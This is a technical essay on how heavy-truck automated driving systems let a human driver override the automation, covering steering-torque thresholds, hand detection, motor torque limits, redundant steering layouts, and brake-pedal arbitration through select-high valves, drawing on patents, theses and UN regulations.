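The simplest override rule uses one fixed torque threshold. In one control scheme in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation disengages whenever the driver's torque exceeds it. A low threshold makes accidental takeovers more likely, while a high one makes the system miss drivers who push gently.

Designers have two other ways to exclude accidental input. A low-pass filter weakens rapid changes in the signal while letting slow ones through. In a JTEKT patent, Wilhelm, Tamura and colleagues apply one to the estimated driver torque before using it to detect hands on the wheel. A hold time requires the signal to stay above the threshold for a set period.

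The example below uses a simple filter with a cut-off of 2 hertz, the upper limit for deliberate steering, and a threshold of 3 N·m. The pushes are invented, but the results follow from the filter's equation. As in Apple's patent, pushes against the motor count immediately, while pushes in the same direction as the motor must last half a second to count.

| Event | Peak after filtering | Against the motor | With the motor |
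|---|---|---|---|
| Pothole: 6 N·m for 0.05 s | 2.8 N·m | Automation stays active | Automation stays active |
| Knee strike: 6 N·m for 0.2 s | 5.5 N·m | Accidental takeover after 0.06 s | Automation stays active |
| Quick deliberate jerk: 6 N·m for 0.4 s | 6.0 N·m | Takeover after 0.06 s | Missed takeover |
| Firm deliberate push: 6 N·m for 1 s | 6.0 N·m | Takeover after 0.06 s | Takeover after 0.56 s |
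| Gentle deliberate pull: 2.5 N·m for 2 s | 2.5 N·m | Missed takeover | Missed takeover |

The filter prevents the pothole from causing an accidental takeover and delays the response to a firm push by only 0.06 seconds. With a faster filter, at 5 hertz, the pothole would reach 4.8 N·m and cause a takeover. A much slower filter, at 0.5 hertz, would also reject the knee strike by reducing its peak to 2.8 N·m. The quick jerk would still register, but a firm push would take 0.22 seconds to do so, and a knee strike only a few hundredths of a second longer would still cause a takeover.

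In the example, the half-second hold filters out the knee strike, but it also filters out the quick jerk and delays detection of the firm push by half a second. Shortening the hold to 0.3 seconds would let the jerk through and still exclude the knee strike, although a knee that stayed against the wheel a little longer would also register. Lowering the threshold to 2 N·m would catch the gentle pull but, without a hold, would also let the pothole through.

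UN Regulation 157 includes a duration in its steering threshold, so a system would apparently have to require the driver to hold even a push against the motor for at least a short time. It would also have to take the driver's attention into account, whereas Apple's tests use only torque, angle and time.

A fixed threshold also works poorly across different speeds. Steering takes more torque at low speed, and Lee and Litkouhi warn that a system may then mistake a slight movement of the wheel for an override. At high speed, a threshold that is too high can make the driver push harder and harder. By the time the automation gives way, the driver is already oversteering and the wheel jerks. They propose requiring more torque at low speed and less at high speed, with allowance for curved and banked roads.

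Other designs adapt to different conditions. *Enhanced vehicle operation* (Ren, Guerra and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that adjusts its estimate of the driver's torque according to how fast the steering wheel is turning, then switches to manual mode if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *Methods And Apparatus To Control A Torque Threshold For Hands On/off Detection* (Farooqi, 2022) adjusts the thresholds for detecting a hand on the wheel according to the speed of the steering rack. *Development and Validation of Hands-off Detection Function for Steering Wheel* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the road surface and vehicle speed, and reports experiments that showed less interference from rough roads.

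Drivers who respond to a takeover request may use little torque. Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, tested 26 people in a sport utility vehicle at 36 km/h. When the automation gradually removed its own steering torque, the drivers applied an average of 0.9 N·m while staying in the lane and 0.33 N·m during a lane change.

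These are averages over takeovers that lasted about eight seconds, so the peaks were presumably higher. The drivers were responding to a request and did not have to overpower a motor. Still, a 3 N·m threshold could easily miss a calm, cooperative takeover. For a requested takeover, it makes more sense to check that the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road, as Regulation 157 requires.

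### What capacitive hand detection adds

Torque sensors can detect both a hand on the wheel and a deliberate push, but the two need different thresholds. The override threshold must be high enough that a resting hand does not trigger it. The threshold for detecting a hand only has to exceed the remaining error in the torque estimate.

Moreillon and colleagues tested such a detector on cobblestones and in automated driving while a driver repeatedly gripped and released the wheel. In the tests they show, it made no errors, and it recognised a grip within a tenth of a second and a release within two seconds. Releases took longer to recognise because a driver's torque also passes briefly through zero whenever she changes from pushing left to pushing right, so the detector had to wait to tell the two apart.

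The method still depends on the driver applying some force. On a straight road, a driver with a light grip may apply almost none, and the system may tell her to put her hands on a wheel she is already holding. *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* (2023) gives this as the reason for using a capacitive sensor instead.

A capacitive sensor is a thin conductive layer under the wheel's covering. It generates an electric field, which a nearby hand alters because the human body conducts electricity. The electronics measure the change in capacitance, the amount of charge the layer stores at a given voltage. Unlike a torque sensor, a capacitive sensor can detect a hand that is not pushing on the wheel.

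The rim sensor responds to a human body, so it can help distinguish a hand from other causes of a large torque residual. If the residual jumps while the sensor detects no contact, the cause may be a pothole or a bag that has fallen against a spoke. The sensor may not distinguish a hand from a knee, however, because it responds to both.

Capacitive sensors also make errors. *Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection* (Kudale and Zhou, 2026), a thesis written with Volvo Cars, lists gloves, moisture, temperature changes and metal objects among the causes. A sensor may miss a fingertip if its sensitivity is too low, or register a hand that is close to the wheel but not touching it if the sensitivity is too high. Gloves could matter more in trucks than in cars, since truck drivers often handle straps, trailer couplings and cargo.

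Even a perfect touch sensor could not show what the driver intends, because she may only be resting her hand, steadying herself on a bump or reaching for a switch. Nakade and colleagues say that capacitive sensing suits detecting hands off the wheel, while torque sensing better shows whether the driver is actively steering. They add that capacitive sensors on the rim do not meet the functional safety level that automotive standards require. Fuchs, a co-author, also worked on JTEKT's torque-based detector, so their preference for torque sensing may not be entirely impartial.

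Combining the sensors gives a better basis for deciding whether the driver is holding the wheel. *Contact State Detection Device, Contact State Detection Method, and Program*, a JTEKT patent application (Moreillon, Tamura and Fuchs, 2020), describes using shaft torque, wheel angle and rim contact to make that decision. An override system could also require both a large residual and a hand on the rim before switching off the ADS. But if the rim sensor missed a gloved hand, that requirement would block a genuine takeover.

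### Evidence from heavy trucks

No heavy-truck maker appears to have published the torque and hold time at which its system yields to the driver. Public descriptions mostly cover how the systems check that a driver is still present.

In *Behind the Wheel of the Plus Autonomous System*, Roberts (2022) describes driving a loaded Peterbilt 579 tractor-trailer with PlusDrive, a Level 2 system. Every 15 seconds he had to confirm his presence by putting pressure on the steering wheel or pressing a button on it. The truck tended to turn the wheel slightly to one side to compensate for wind or a sloping road. Plus's driver usually kept a constant light pressure against that turn, which counted as confirmation without ending the automation. Drivers new to the system tended to move the wheel much more than necessary.

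On this truck, then, light pressure against the motor means the driver is present, and a system that treated all resistance as an override would be unusable. Drivers of the Mercedes-Benz Actros can also take their hands off the wheel for up to 15 seconds before the warnings begin, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Mercedes-Benz Actros Loaded with ADAS, Active Safety Tech*.

Engineers cannot simply copy a car's torque threshold to a truck, because a truck's steering wheel is larger. A threshold of 3 N·m requires a push of about 16 newtons at the rim of a car's steering wheel but only 13 newtons at the rim of a truck's, so the same setting would be easier to trigger by accident. Both forces are well below the 50-newton limit that UN rules set for overriding some assistance functions.

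The expected torque is also harder to calculate for a truck, because most trucks have hydraulic power steering. Loof, Besselink and Nijmeijer (2021), in *Modelling, parametrisation and validation of a truck steering-system*, had to include the hydraulic valve, the flexible supply hose and the compression of the fluid in their model of steering wheel torque. They set its parameters and checked its predictions on a test bench, without the effects of potholes, crosswinds or a driver's knees touching the wheel.

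## What lets a driver overpower the steering motor?

A driver can overpower the steering motor on a truck with an intact steering shaft because the controller limits the motor's torque to less than she can apply. Her push turns the wheels even if the truck never registers it as an override. Without a shaft, her hands have no mechanical connection to the road wheels, so she can steer only if the electronics carry out her command.

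### The torque limit

An ADS steers by correcting the difference between the truck's position and its planned path. The further a driver steers the truck off that path, the more torque the controller makes the motor apply against her. A limit on the motor's torque stops this increase, so she can turn the wheel her way by applying more torque than the limit.

Suppose the limit is 8 N·m. The motor is pushing left with all of it, and the driver pushes right with 11 N·m, which takes about 49 newtons at the rim of a truck's steering wheel:

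net torque = 11 N·m − 8 N·m = 3 N·m to the right

A torque of three newton-metres could not turn the wheels of a loaded truck by itself, but the hydraulic assistance amplifies it. The doctoral thesis *Redundant Steering System for Highly Automated Driving of Trucks* (Herold, 2019) describes a layout in which the motor sits above the hydraulic valve. The valve responds to the sum of the driver's and motor's torques, so the hydraulic force acts in the direction of the stronger one. The driver therefore has to overcome the motor's torque, but not the much larger hydraulic force.

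In a research system from the truck maker MAN, the motor sits below the valve, and only the driver's torque opens the valve. The hydraulics should therefore help the driver against the motor from the start. The drawback is that the motor has to steer with its own torque, without hydraulic help.

The controller has to limit the steering motor's torque because the motors are strong. Bosch's Servotwin, which adds a motor to hydraulic steering, can apply 65 N·m to the gear's input shaft, according to Herold. A driver would need to apply about 290 newtons at the rim to resist that torque. If a fault made the motor apply full torque, a limit inside the faulty software might not help, so the steering system must also detect unwanted torque and shut the motor off. Engineers call a motor that stops applying torque after a fault "fail-silent".

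If the truck does not detect the driver's push, she can still steer, but the motor keeps opposing her with up to 8 N·m. She has to keep pushing against it for the whole manoeuvre, and when she relaxes, the truck returns to its old path, as Park's Cascadia did. A push of 6 N·m would barely move the wheel, since the motor can match it.

### Fading out the motor

Once the controller registers an override that ends the automation, it has to remove the motor's opposing torque. If it does so instantly, the net torque jumps from 3 N·m to the driver's full 11 N·m before she can relax her arms, and the hydraulics amplify the jump.

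Suppose this carries the steering wheel 24 degrees too far. With the 24-to-1 steering gear in Herold's design, the Pitman arm swings by one degree, and the road wheels turn by roughly as much. For a truck with a 4-metre wheelbase at 80 km/h, ignoring tyre slip:

sideways acceleration = speed² × wheel angle ÷ wheelbase

(22.2 m/s)² × 0.0175 ÷ 4 m ≈ 2.2 m/s²

Herold puts the maximum lateral acceleration that trucks can withstand at 4 to 6 m/s², because their high centre of gravity makes them prone to rolling over. A moderate overshoot could produce about half of the lower figure, and a truck in a bend is already under some lateral acceleration.

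Fading out the motor's torque gives the driver time to ease off. If the torque falls evenly from 8 N·m to zero over half a second, she loses only 1.6 N·m of resistance in the first tenth of a second. But the motor still partly resists her until the fade ends. A driver swerving around something has the greatest need for immediate control, and she is also likely to be pushing hardest and so to get the biggest jolt from a sudden release.

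Herold lists a steep drop, a slower fade and a reduction in steps as options. He considers a complete shutdown the most effective response to a driver's intervention but leaves the detailed choice open.

He also proposes a sliding threshold, under which a hard push ends the automation quickly and a gentler one takes longer. This could reduce the jolt, because a driver who pushes gently and steadily would get control before building up much force.

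In a bend, the motor may be supplying the torque that holds the truck in the curve. If that torque stops abruptly as the driver takes over, the front wheels tend to straighten and the truck runs wide unless the driver replaces it. For lane-keeping assistance in heavy vehicles, UN Regulation 79 limits sideways acceleration to 2.5 m/s² and the rate at which the system changes it to an average of 5 m/s³ over half a second. If the second limit also applies to the release of torque, which the regulation does not state explicitly, a system cornering at the maximum sideways acceleration would need at least half a second to release the torque.

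### How hard a loaded truck is to steer

Regulation 79 limits the force a driver may need to steer, both with the power assistance intact and after it fails. For the heaviest goods vehicles, UNECE's *Regulation No 79* (2008) gives these values:

| Condition | Maximum force at the rim | Torque on a wheel of 0.225 m radius | Time allowed | Turning radius to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering intact | 200 N | 45 N·m | 4 s | 12 m, or full lock if the truck cannot turn that tightly |
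| After a failure | 450 N | 101 N·m | 6 s | 20 m |
| After a failure, rigid truck with two or more steered axles | 500 N | 113 N·m | 6 s | 20 m |

In the test, a driver steers the fully loaded truck from straight ahead into a spiral at 10 km/h. The effort limits date from January 2003 at the latest, when an amendment to the United Nations' *Uniform provisions concerning the approval of vehicles with regard to steering equipment* (2003) took effect. Herold gives equivalent torques from the 2018 version. The regulation has since reached its 04 series, whose seventh supplement took effect in September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs says that supplement aligns the regulation with the rules on driver assistance, which suggests that it did not change the effort limits.

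A force of 450 newtons is about the weight of 46 kilograms and nine times the 50-newton limit on the force needed to override an assistance function. Even in a truck that meets the rules, a driver may therefore need both arms and much of her strength to make a slow turn after a failure.

Herold's simulations roughly indicate the effort needed at other speeds. He checked his model against measurements on a loaded 12-tonne truck, then used it to calculate the torque that a 26-tonne truck needs at the Pitman arm. Dividing that torque by the gear ratio of 24 and the steering wheel radius of 0.225 metres gives the force needed at the rim without assistance. Friction in the gear would add to this force.

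| Manoeuvre | Highest torque at the Pitman arm | Force at the rim without assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane change | 1,100 N·m | about 200 N |
| Swerve to avoid an obstacle | 2,000 N·m | about 370 N |
| Turning off a rural road | 3,000 N·m | about 560 N |
| Steering at a standstill | 8,250 N·m | about 1,530 N |

A driver could still change lanes on a motorway, but a brisk turn onto a side road would take more force than the regulation's maximum, and nobody could turn the wheels at a standstill. These estimates use the upper ends of Herold's ranges, so a driver who slows down before turning should need less force as long as the truck keeps rolling. According to Herold, trucks with very high front axle loads need a second hydraulic circuit because a driver could not steer them by muscle alone.

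The regulation also forbids any immediate change in steering angle when the engine stops or the assistance fails, although the wheel may become heavy in the middle of a bend.

A proposed change would make the test after a failure slightly easier to pass. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) records that a UN working group has approved an amended proposal to let the manufacturer first drive up to ten figures of eight with the steering intact. This is meant to stabilise the oil temperature, presumably because cold oil is thicker and resists the driver. It should make results more consistent, but if the steering fails soon after a cold start on the road, the oil will not have warmed up in this way.

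### Hydraulic steering with an added motor

In this layout, if the motor or its controller fails passively, the ADS can no longer steer, but the driver can still steer through the shaft with normal hydraulic assistance. The same is true if electrical power is lost, as long as the engine still drives the hydraulic pump.

If the hydraulics fail instead, the motor can steer with its own torque. At a gear ratio of 24, the Servotwin's 65 N·m would become 1,560 N·m at the Pitman arm. That would be enough for a lane change in Herold's 26-tonne truck, but not for every swerve or for turning off a rural road.

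A driverless truck needs more than one steering motor. ZF supplies the autonomous-truck company Kodiak with a redundant version of its ReAX system, in which a second steering actuator takes over if the first fails. According to Truck News' *ZF supplying redundant steering system to autonomous truck maker Kodiak AI* (2025), Kodiak's sixth-generation truck, unveiled in January 2024, already had ZF's redundant actuators. ZF had been supplying the system since earlier in 2025, and Kodiak had most recently ordered 100 of them, though this does not mean that 100 trucks are using it. The announcement gives no torque limit for either actuator when a driver steers against it.

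Another design, used in Knorr-Bremse's iHSA module, has a small motor of no more than 100 watts that turns a sleeve inside the hydraulic valve and does not act on the steering shaft. The engine-driven pump supplies the steering force. The sleeve could stick in an open position, and the hydraulics would then keep steering the truck to one side.

Herold proposes mechanical stops that would let the driver win even then. The valve's opening depends on the difference between two angles:

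valve opening = driver's twist − sleeve's twist

The stops let the driver twist the valve twice as far as the sleeve can, for example by 4 degrees instead of 2. If the sleeve sticks at its maximum of 2 degrees to the left, the driver can cancel its effect by twisting the valve 2 degrees to the left, and the hydraulics stop steering. At 4 degrees, the valve is open by 2 degrees the other way, and the hydraulics push in the direction she wants. Herold sets a maximum of 12.5 N·m for this override, which is 50 newtons on a wheel with a radius of 0.25 metres.

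This guarantee is stronger than a torque limit in software because it needs no sensor, controller or electrical power. However, it remains a design in a thesis, and Herold does not report testing it on a truck.

His complete system combines this valve with a separate electric motor, so that either the motor or the hydraulics could bring the truck to a safe stop alone. Knorr-Bremse also has a redundant electrohydraulic system, called rAHPS. Automotive World reports an order to equip 1,100 trucks and buses from a Japanese manufacturer with rAHPS as part of a government-funded project on Level 4 driving. The vehicles had not yet received the equipment at the time of the report.

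### Fully electric steering with duplicated parts

Fully electric power steering has no oil, pump or hydraulic valve. The steering shaft remains, so the driver again relies on a torque limit to overpower the motor. But the motor has to be much stronger because it does all the work the hydraulics used to do.

In 2019 Herold ruled out this layout for heavy trucks with a 24-volt supply because it needed too much peak power. His target of 3,500 watts would draw 146 amperes, but the truck's electrical network could sustain only 110. The battery stored enough energy, holding thousands of times the 3,800 joules needed at the Pitman arm in his worst case, which was steering for another 5 kilometres on a rural road and then turning off.

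According to Automotive World, a leading truck manufacturer ordered Knorr-Bremse's electric power steering for its entire commercial vehicle fleet, with supply starting in 2025. The order is for the ordinary version, which can rely on a driver to take over if it fails.

The redundant version, called rEPS, duplicates the electric motor and the control system's hardware and software, according to Automotive World. Kamyonum's *Knorr-Bremse to Launch Redundant Braking System for Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* reports that Knorr-Bremse is still developing rEPS. The production start planned for 2027 is for the redundant brakes. A German research project, ATLAS-L4, has already validated core components of both the braking and the steering technology.

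Herold describes a Bosch steering motor for cars that has two independent sets of windings, each with its own power electronics and processor. If one set fails, the other still provides at least half of the assistance.

With half its torque, a motor strong enough to steer Herold's 26-tonne truck at a standstill would still supply about 4,100 N·m at the Pitman arm, more than any of the moving manoeuvres in the table requires. The ADS could keep steering to a safe stop, and a driver who took over would have enough help to turn off the road.

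Two identical halves can still fail together if they run the same faulty software or share a power supply, so Herold prefers two different technologies, such as a motor and hydraulics. If both halves of an electric system failed, the driver would have only the shaft and her own strength, and the 450-newton limit would apply.

### Steer-by-wire without a shaft

In steer-by-wire, sensors measure the driver's steering input, a controller interprets it, and a motor turns the road wheels. A second motor, the feedback actuator, turns or resists the steering wheel to give the driver a sense of the road. The driver can overpower this motor by hand, but the road wheels respond only if the controller accepts the input.

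Her authority therefore depends on arbitration in software, and a missed override could leave her turning a wheel that does nothing.

According to Herold, such a system needs three sets of sensors and at least two actuators, because nobody would be steering if its only motor went passive. The controller needs a third sensor to outvote a faulty one, since it cannot tell which of two disagreeing sensors is right.

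UNECE's 2005 text already allowed steering without a mechanical connection, but set stricter rules for it. After a failure in the part that carries the steering signals, the truck must still meet the limits for intact steering, which cap steering force at 200 newtons rather than 450. If the energy source for the steering signals fails, the stored energy must be enough for at least 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h, with loops 40 metres across, or about 6 kilometres of continuous turning over 36 minutes. The test starts at the charge level that first triggers a warning to the driver.

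Nexteer, an American steering supplier, offers trucks both an added motor on the steering column and steer-by-wire. Nexteer's *The Heavy-Duty Transition* (2026) presents the column motor as a way to keep existing hydraulics and steer-by-wire as the next step towards Level 4 freight. Nexteer says its steer-by-wire recently entered series production, but names no heavy truck that uses it. Nabtesco's *Steer-by-wire platform for heavy commercial vehicles* advertises another system without hydraulics, for automation up to Level 5. Both are suppliers' descriptions of their own products, and neither gives the rule for when a driver's input would prevail.

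The layouts compare as follows, assuming that a failed motor or controller goes passive:

| | Hydraulics with one added motor | Electric with duplicated parts | Steer-by-wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver's authority** | Shaft and torque limit | Shaft and torque limit | Arbitration in software |
| **Loss of electrical power** | Driver steers with hydraulic help; ADS cannot steer | Second supply keeps part of the assistance; without one, driver steers by muscle | Second supply keeps steering; without one, nobody can steer |
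| **Loss of one motor or winding** | Driver steers with hydraulic help; ADS cannot steer | Remaining winding steers with about half the torque | Second actuator steers |
| **Loss of one controller** | Driver steers with hydraulic help; ADS cannot steer | Second controller takes over | Second controller takes over |

### Steering with the brakes

A truck can also steer by braking its wheels individually. Each front tyre touches the road slightly outside the axis around which the wheel swivels. Braking only the right front wheel therefore swivels it to the right, and the tie rod turns the left wheel with it. The uneven braking also pulls the whole truck to the right.

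The distance between the tyre's contact point and the axis, called the scrub radius, determines how much torque this produces:

steering torque ≈ braking force × scrub radius

Herold's 26-tonne truck has a scrub radius of 7 centimetres. On a dry road, one front tyre can provide about 29 kilonewtons of braking force before it slides, which produces roughly 2,020 N·m of torque at the Pitman arm. On a wet road, the torque falls to 1,443 N·m. Either is enough for a motorway lane change, but a hard swerve may need more than 1,443 N·m, and a turn off a rural road can need up to 3,000 N·m. Herold therefore rejects brake steering as the only fallback for a truck that must handle every kind of road.

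Suppliers are more favourable to steering with the brakes. In Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy Is Coming to Commercial Vehicles*, Dirk Wohltmann of ZF says the existing brakes are an alternative to a second steering controller and actuator, and that reusing components can save weight and complexity. According to All About Industries' *Knorr-Bremse Introduces Redundant Brake System for Autonomous Trucks*, Knorr-Bremse combines brake-based steering with its duplicated electric steering as an additional, independent level of redundancy.

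The disagreement depends partly on where the truck will drive. Kamyonum reports that Knorr-Bremse expects freight runs between hubs on fixed motorway corridors to be among the first uses of its redundant brakes. On such a route, a truck that loses its steering mainly has to stay in its lane and reach the hard shoulder, and Herold's figures favour brake steering for that task. If the truck also had duplicated steering, brake steering would matter only after two failures.

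Even there, brake steering is a crude substitute. Producing 1,100 N·m takes about 16 kilonewtons of braking force, which slows a 26-tonne truck by 0.6 m/s² unless the engine compensates. Over five seconds, the truck would lose up to 11 km/h. Herold adds that brake steering is less precise than a proper steering system and that bouncing wheels disturb it. The front wheels must also be free to swivel, so a jammed steering gear would leave only the sideways pull of the uneven braking.

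If the steering shaft were intact, the driver would feel brake steering through the steering wheel. If the hydraulics had failed, holding the road wheels straight against 1,100 N·m would take about 200 newtons at the steering wheel rim, four times the 50-newton limit for assistance functions. As the driver took over, the controller would have to release the brake on the braked wheel gradually, so that her own force did not turn the truck the other way.

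## How can a foot on the brake pedal always add braking?

A foot on the brake pedal can always add braking if the truck compares the driver's request with the automation's and applies the higher one. A valve can make that comparison using air pressure alone, or a controller can make it in software. If the automation is already braking harder than the driver wants, however, easing off the pedal does not reduce the braking, so the truck needs another way to release the brakes.

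Pressing the brake pedal can almost always add braking, but the pedal cannot deliver more pressure than the tanks hold. Once the tyres reach the limit of their grip, anti-lock control lets air out of the brakes however hard the driver presses.

### How an EBS uses the pedal

In a truck with an electronic braking system (EBS), pressing the pedal produces an electrical signal from the pedal sensors and an air signal from the foot valve. *Dual-control electro-pneumatic foot brake system and method* (2025), a patent owned by the brake maker Bendix, describes how the truck uses them:

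1. The controller converts the pedal travel into a deceleration.
2. It works out the pressure needed for that deceleration, allowing for the truck's weight, the distribution of the load, any trailer and the driving conditions.
3. It sends commands to a module at each axle, which can let air into the brakes, hold it there or let it out.
4. Air from the foot valve also reaches the axle modules, but they can ignore it in favour of the electronic commands.
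5. If the electronics fail, the modules use the air signal instead.

Each axle module needs both an electrical and a pneumatic control input, as in *Heavy Duty Vehicle Redundant Braking System*, a Volvo patent. A Volvo fact sheet on the company's EBS describes the backup as two independent pneumatic circuits, like those of a conventional truck.

The pedal probably feels different on backup air. Under electronic control, pressing the pedal halfway sets a target deceleration, and the controller raises the brake pressure if the truck is heavy. On backup air, pressing it halfway delivers roughly the same pressure whatever the load, so the driver of a full truck has to press further to get the same deceleration. Skids are also more likely. According to Auto Innovations, conventional systems often fall back on "purely pneumatic, unregulated" braking, without the electronic control that keeps the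 vehicle stable.

While the electronics are working, software handles both the driver's braking request and the automation's. The Bendix controller can use the greater of the signals from two pedals, and the same method would work for a pedal and an ADS. This would satisfy UN Regulation 157, which requires the driver's braking to override the ADS's when the driver brakes harder.

If the axle modules ignore pedal air until they detect an electronic failure, a controller that keeps sending plausible but wrong commands could prevent the driver from adding braking. Making the comparison in a valve avoids this problem.

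### The select-high valve

A select-high valve has two inlets, one outlet and a small shuttle that slides between the inlets. The higher pressure pushes the shuttle against the opposite inlet and closes it, so that:

brake pressure = max(automated pressure, pedal pressure)

The shuttle valve needs no electricity, sensor or software, and ordinary tractors already have one in the line to the trailer. When the driver presses the pedal, the shuttle moves and lets air from the foot valve through, as the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Brake Application* illustrates.

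The table shows what the rule does at different pressures. One bar is about 14.5 psi.

| Automated pressure | Pedal pressure | Brake pressure | Effect of the pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bar | 1 bar | 2 bar | None |
| 2 bar | 3.5 bar | 3.5 bar | Braking increases |
| 6 bar | 0 bar | 6 bar | Brakes stay on |
| 6 bar | 3.5 bar | 6 bar | None |
| 6 bar | 7 bar | 7 bar | Braking increases |

The valve passes on the higher of the two pressures, not their sum, so 2 bar and 3.5 bar give 3.5 bar. The first part of the pedal's travel therefore adds no braking while the automation is braking, and a driver who presses gently might think the pedal has failed. Adding the pressures would remove this dead zone, but two moderate requests could then combine into a violent stop.

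The rule also determines whether brake pressure changes at handover. If the driver is pressing at 3.5 bar when the ADS stops braking at 2 bar, the pressure stays the same. If she is pressing at only 1 bar, it drops from 2 bar to 1 just as she takes over. The controller could soften the drop by reducing the automated pressure gradually, much as it can fade out a steering motor.

### When the automation will not let go

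Suppose a fault holds the automated line at 6 bar while the truck is on a clear motorway. The driver takes her foot off the pedal, but the shuttle stays where it is and the truck keeps braking. To release the brakes, something has to lower the pressure on the automated side.

One way is to vent the automated line to the atmosphere. Air in the brake chambers then flows out through the select-high valve until the pressure matches the driver's demand. But if the fault is a supply valve stuck open, air from the tank keeps refilling the line, so the vent has to release air faster than it arrives.

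Isolating the line from the tank stops the refilling but does not release the brakes, because the air already in the line and chambers is trapped. A valve that closes the supply and vents the brake side to the atmosphere in one movement solves both problems.

Anti-lock valves could also help release a stuck brake if they sit between the select-high valve and the brakes. In *Redundant motion control for a vehicle with a redundant braking arrangement* (2023), another Volvo patent, an anti-lock valve can block incoming air and let air out of the chamber to stop a wheel from locking. To release a stuck brake this way, the anti-lock electronics would have to be working and detect that the pressure was unwanted.

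It is hard to tell whether the truck should be braking. If the controller has commanded 2 bar and a sensor measures 6, the valve is faulty and venting the air is right. If the controller has commanded 6 bar, the valve is working, but the pressure reading cannot show whether the command was a mistake. The driver may think the truck is braking for nothing because she has not seen the stationary traffic that the radar has detected. If she could release the brakes at once, she might drive into it.

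Designers face the same choice when the power fails. In *Vehicle braking system and method*, Tiwari and Brown (2020) propose two opposite settings for their electronic brake valve. They prefer a valve that closes when it loses power, which keeps air from leaking out of the brake lines. With a driver aboard, the valve can instead open and release the pressure. The driver can still brake with the pedal, and can move the truck without first restarting the failed system.

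Closing the valve preserves only the braking already under way. A truck that was cruising when the power failed would have no brake pressure to keep, so something else, such as the spring brakes, would have to stop it.

### Whether pedal air gets through without software

Tiwari and Brown's patent, which belongs to Starsky Robotics, covers trucks built without electronic braking. The design adds an electronic valve in parallel with the foot valve, so both draw on the same air supply and feed the same brakes.

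If the two valves were simply joined, air from the electronic valve would escape through the foot valve, which connects its outlet to the atmosphere when the driver is not pressing the pedal. A one-way check valve after each would prevent that, but would also trap air in the brake chambers.

The patent's answer is a single check valve after the foot valve. The electronic valve's exhaust leads into the pipe between the foot valve and the check valve, which gives the air these routes:

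- When only the electronic valve is braking, its air goes to the brakes, and the check valve stops it from escaping through the foot valve.
- When only the driver is braking, pedal air reaches the brakes through the check valve and also backwards through the unpowered electronic valve.
- When neither is braking, air from the chambers flows back through the electronic valve and out through the foot valve's exhaust.

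Air from the brake pedal can apply the brakes even with every computer off. Releasing them is less certain, because the air can leave only through the electronic valve. If that valve stuck shut, the driver could apply the brakes but not release them. A valve designed to close on power loss would cause the same problem whenever power failed. Tiwari and Brown instead suggest a two-way check valve, in effect a select-high valve, which gives the air another way out.

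The truck can also take commands from a remote operator. A motor under the pedal pulls it down according to a wireless signal, while the truck's computer sets the electronic valve to a matching pressure. The motor preferably leaves room for a person in the seat to press the pedal too. If the signal stops for longer than a set time (examples range from 0.1 to 10 seconds), the electronic valve can apply the brakes without the signal.

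Under the patent, when several people or systems send commands, the controller can choose the hardest braking, take an average or rank one source above another. Even with an average, the driver would get all the braking she asked for. If she asked for 60% and the remote operator for 20%, the controller would command only 40%, but her foot on the foot valve would still send the full 60% to the brakes through the check valve.

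Beaulieu, Pitts and colleagues (2025) designed the Bendix system for a different conflict, between two human driving positions. Some refuse trucks have a full set of controls on each side so that the driver can sit next to the kerb. With purely pneumatic control, a check valve passes on the higher of the two pedals' pressures. With EBS, the second pedal may have only an electrical connection, so a driver on that side would have no brakes if the electronics failed.

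In this design, air from the second pedal operates an actuator that pushes open the first pedal's foot valve. That valve then sends air to the axles, just as it would if someone pressed the first pedal. Once the axle modules have switched to the air signal, either pedal can brake the truck without software. The second pedal's backup depends on the first foot valve, so a jam in that valve could disable both pedals' backup.

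*Methods and systems for implementing a redundant brake system* (2026), a Waymo patent, describes a heavy truck in which air from the brake pedal passes through two electronic braking assemblies on its way to the brakes. Each assembly contains a valve that lets the highest pressure through, so the driver can build up brake pressure even while the automation is active.

The same patent describes a layout with three brake controllers. The third works in parallel with the second, and select-high valves pass on the higher of their two pressures. This pressure is a control signal that opens larger valves at the axles and the trailer connection.

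If the primary controller fails, backup valves inside it and elsewhere must open to let the control air through. The patent suggests cutting power to the primary controller to make sure they open. Air from the brake pedal that takes the same route would presumably depend on those valves too, so something may have to switch off a faulty controller before that air can get past it.

In the Volvo patent with two circuits, the pedal only sends an electrical signal to two controllers, each with its own power supply and air circuit. The circuits meet at a select-high valve beside each brake chamber, but both pressures come from the controllers, and the patent describes no path for air from the pedal. If both controllers failed, pressing the pedal would do nothing, and the parking brake would be the remaining way to stop.

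### Where anti-lock control sits

Anti-lock control works by lowering the brake pressure below what the driver or the automation commands. A select-high valve can defeat it. Suppose the only anti-lock valve is on the automated line, before the select-high valve. On ice it lowers the automated pressure to 2 bar, but the driver's pedal is supplying 5 bar, so the select-high valve passes on 5 bar and the wheel locks. To prevent this, either each line needs its own anti-lock valve, or a single anti-lock valve must come after the select-high valve.

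The Volvo patent describes both solutions. In one version, each circuit has an anti-lock valve for each wheel, operated by that circuit's own controller. The circuits share only the last pipe to the brake chamber. A truck with four brake chambers therefore needs eight anti-lock valves.

The other version has one anti-lock valve per wheel after the select-high valve, and both controllers can command it. This design uses four fewer valves, but if an anti-lock valve jams, neither circuit can properly control the brake at that wheel.

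Waymo's automated pressure enters the brake system the same way pedal pressure does. It then passes through the truck's standard anti-lock and stability functions, which work the same whether a foot or a computer produced the pressure. In the Bendix design, the axle modules come after both foot valves and can release air at the wheels. They need electronics to do so, so pedal air in backup mode may reach the brakes without anti-lock control.

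Tiwari and Brown join their two air lines near the foot valve and leave the truck's original brakes in place, so any factory anti-lock valves further along the line should still work on air from either source.

| Patent | Where the driver's and other commands meet | Pedal air reaches the brakes without software | Anti-lock control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and Brown (Starsky, 10,538,226) | Just after the foot valve | Yes | Presumably the truck's own, further along the line |
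| Beaulieu and colleagues (Bendix, 12,391,230) | In software; on backup air, at the first foot valve | Yes, once the axle modules switch to air | In the axle modules |
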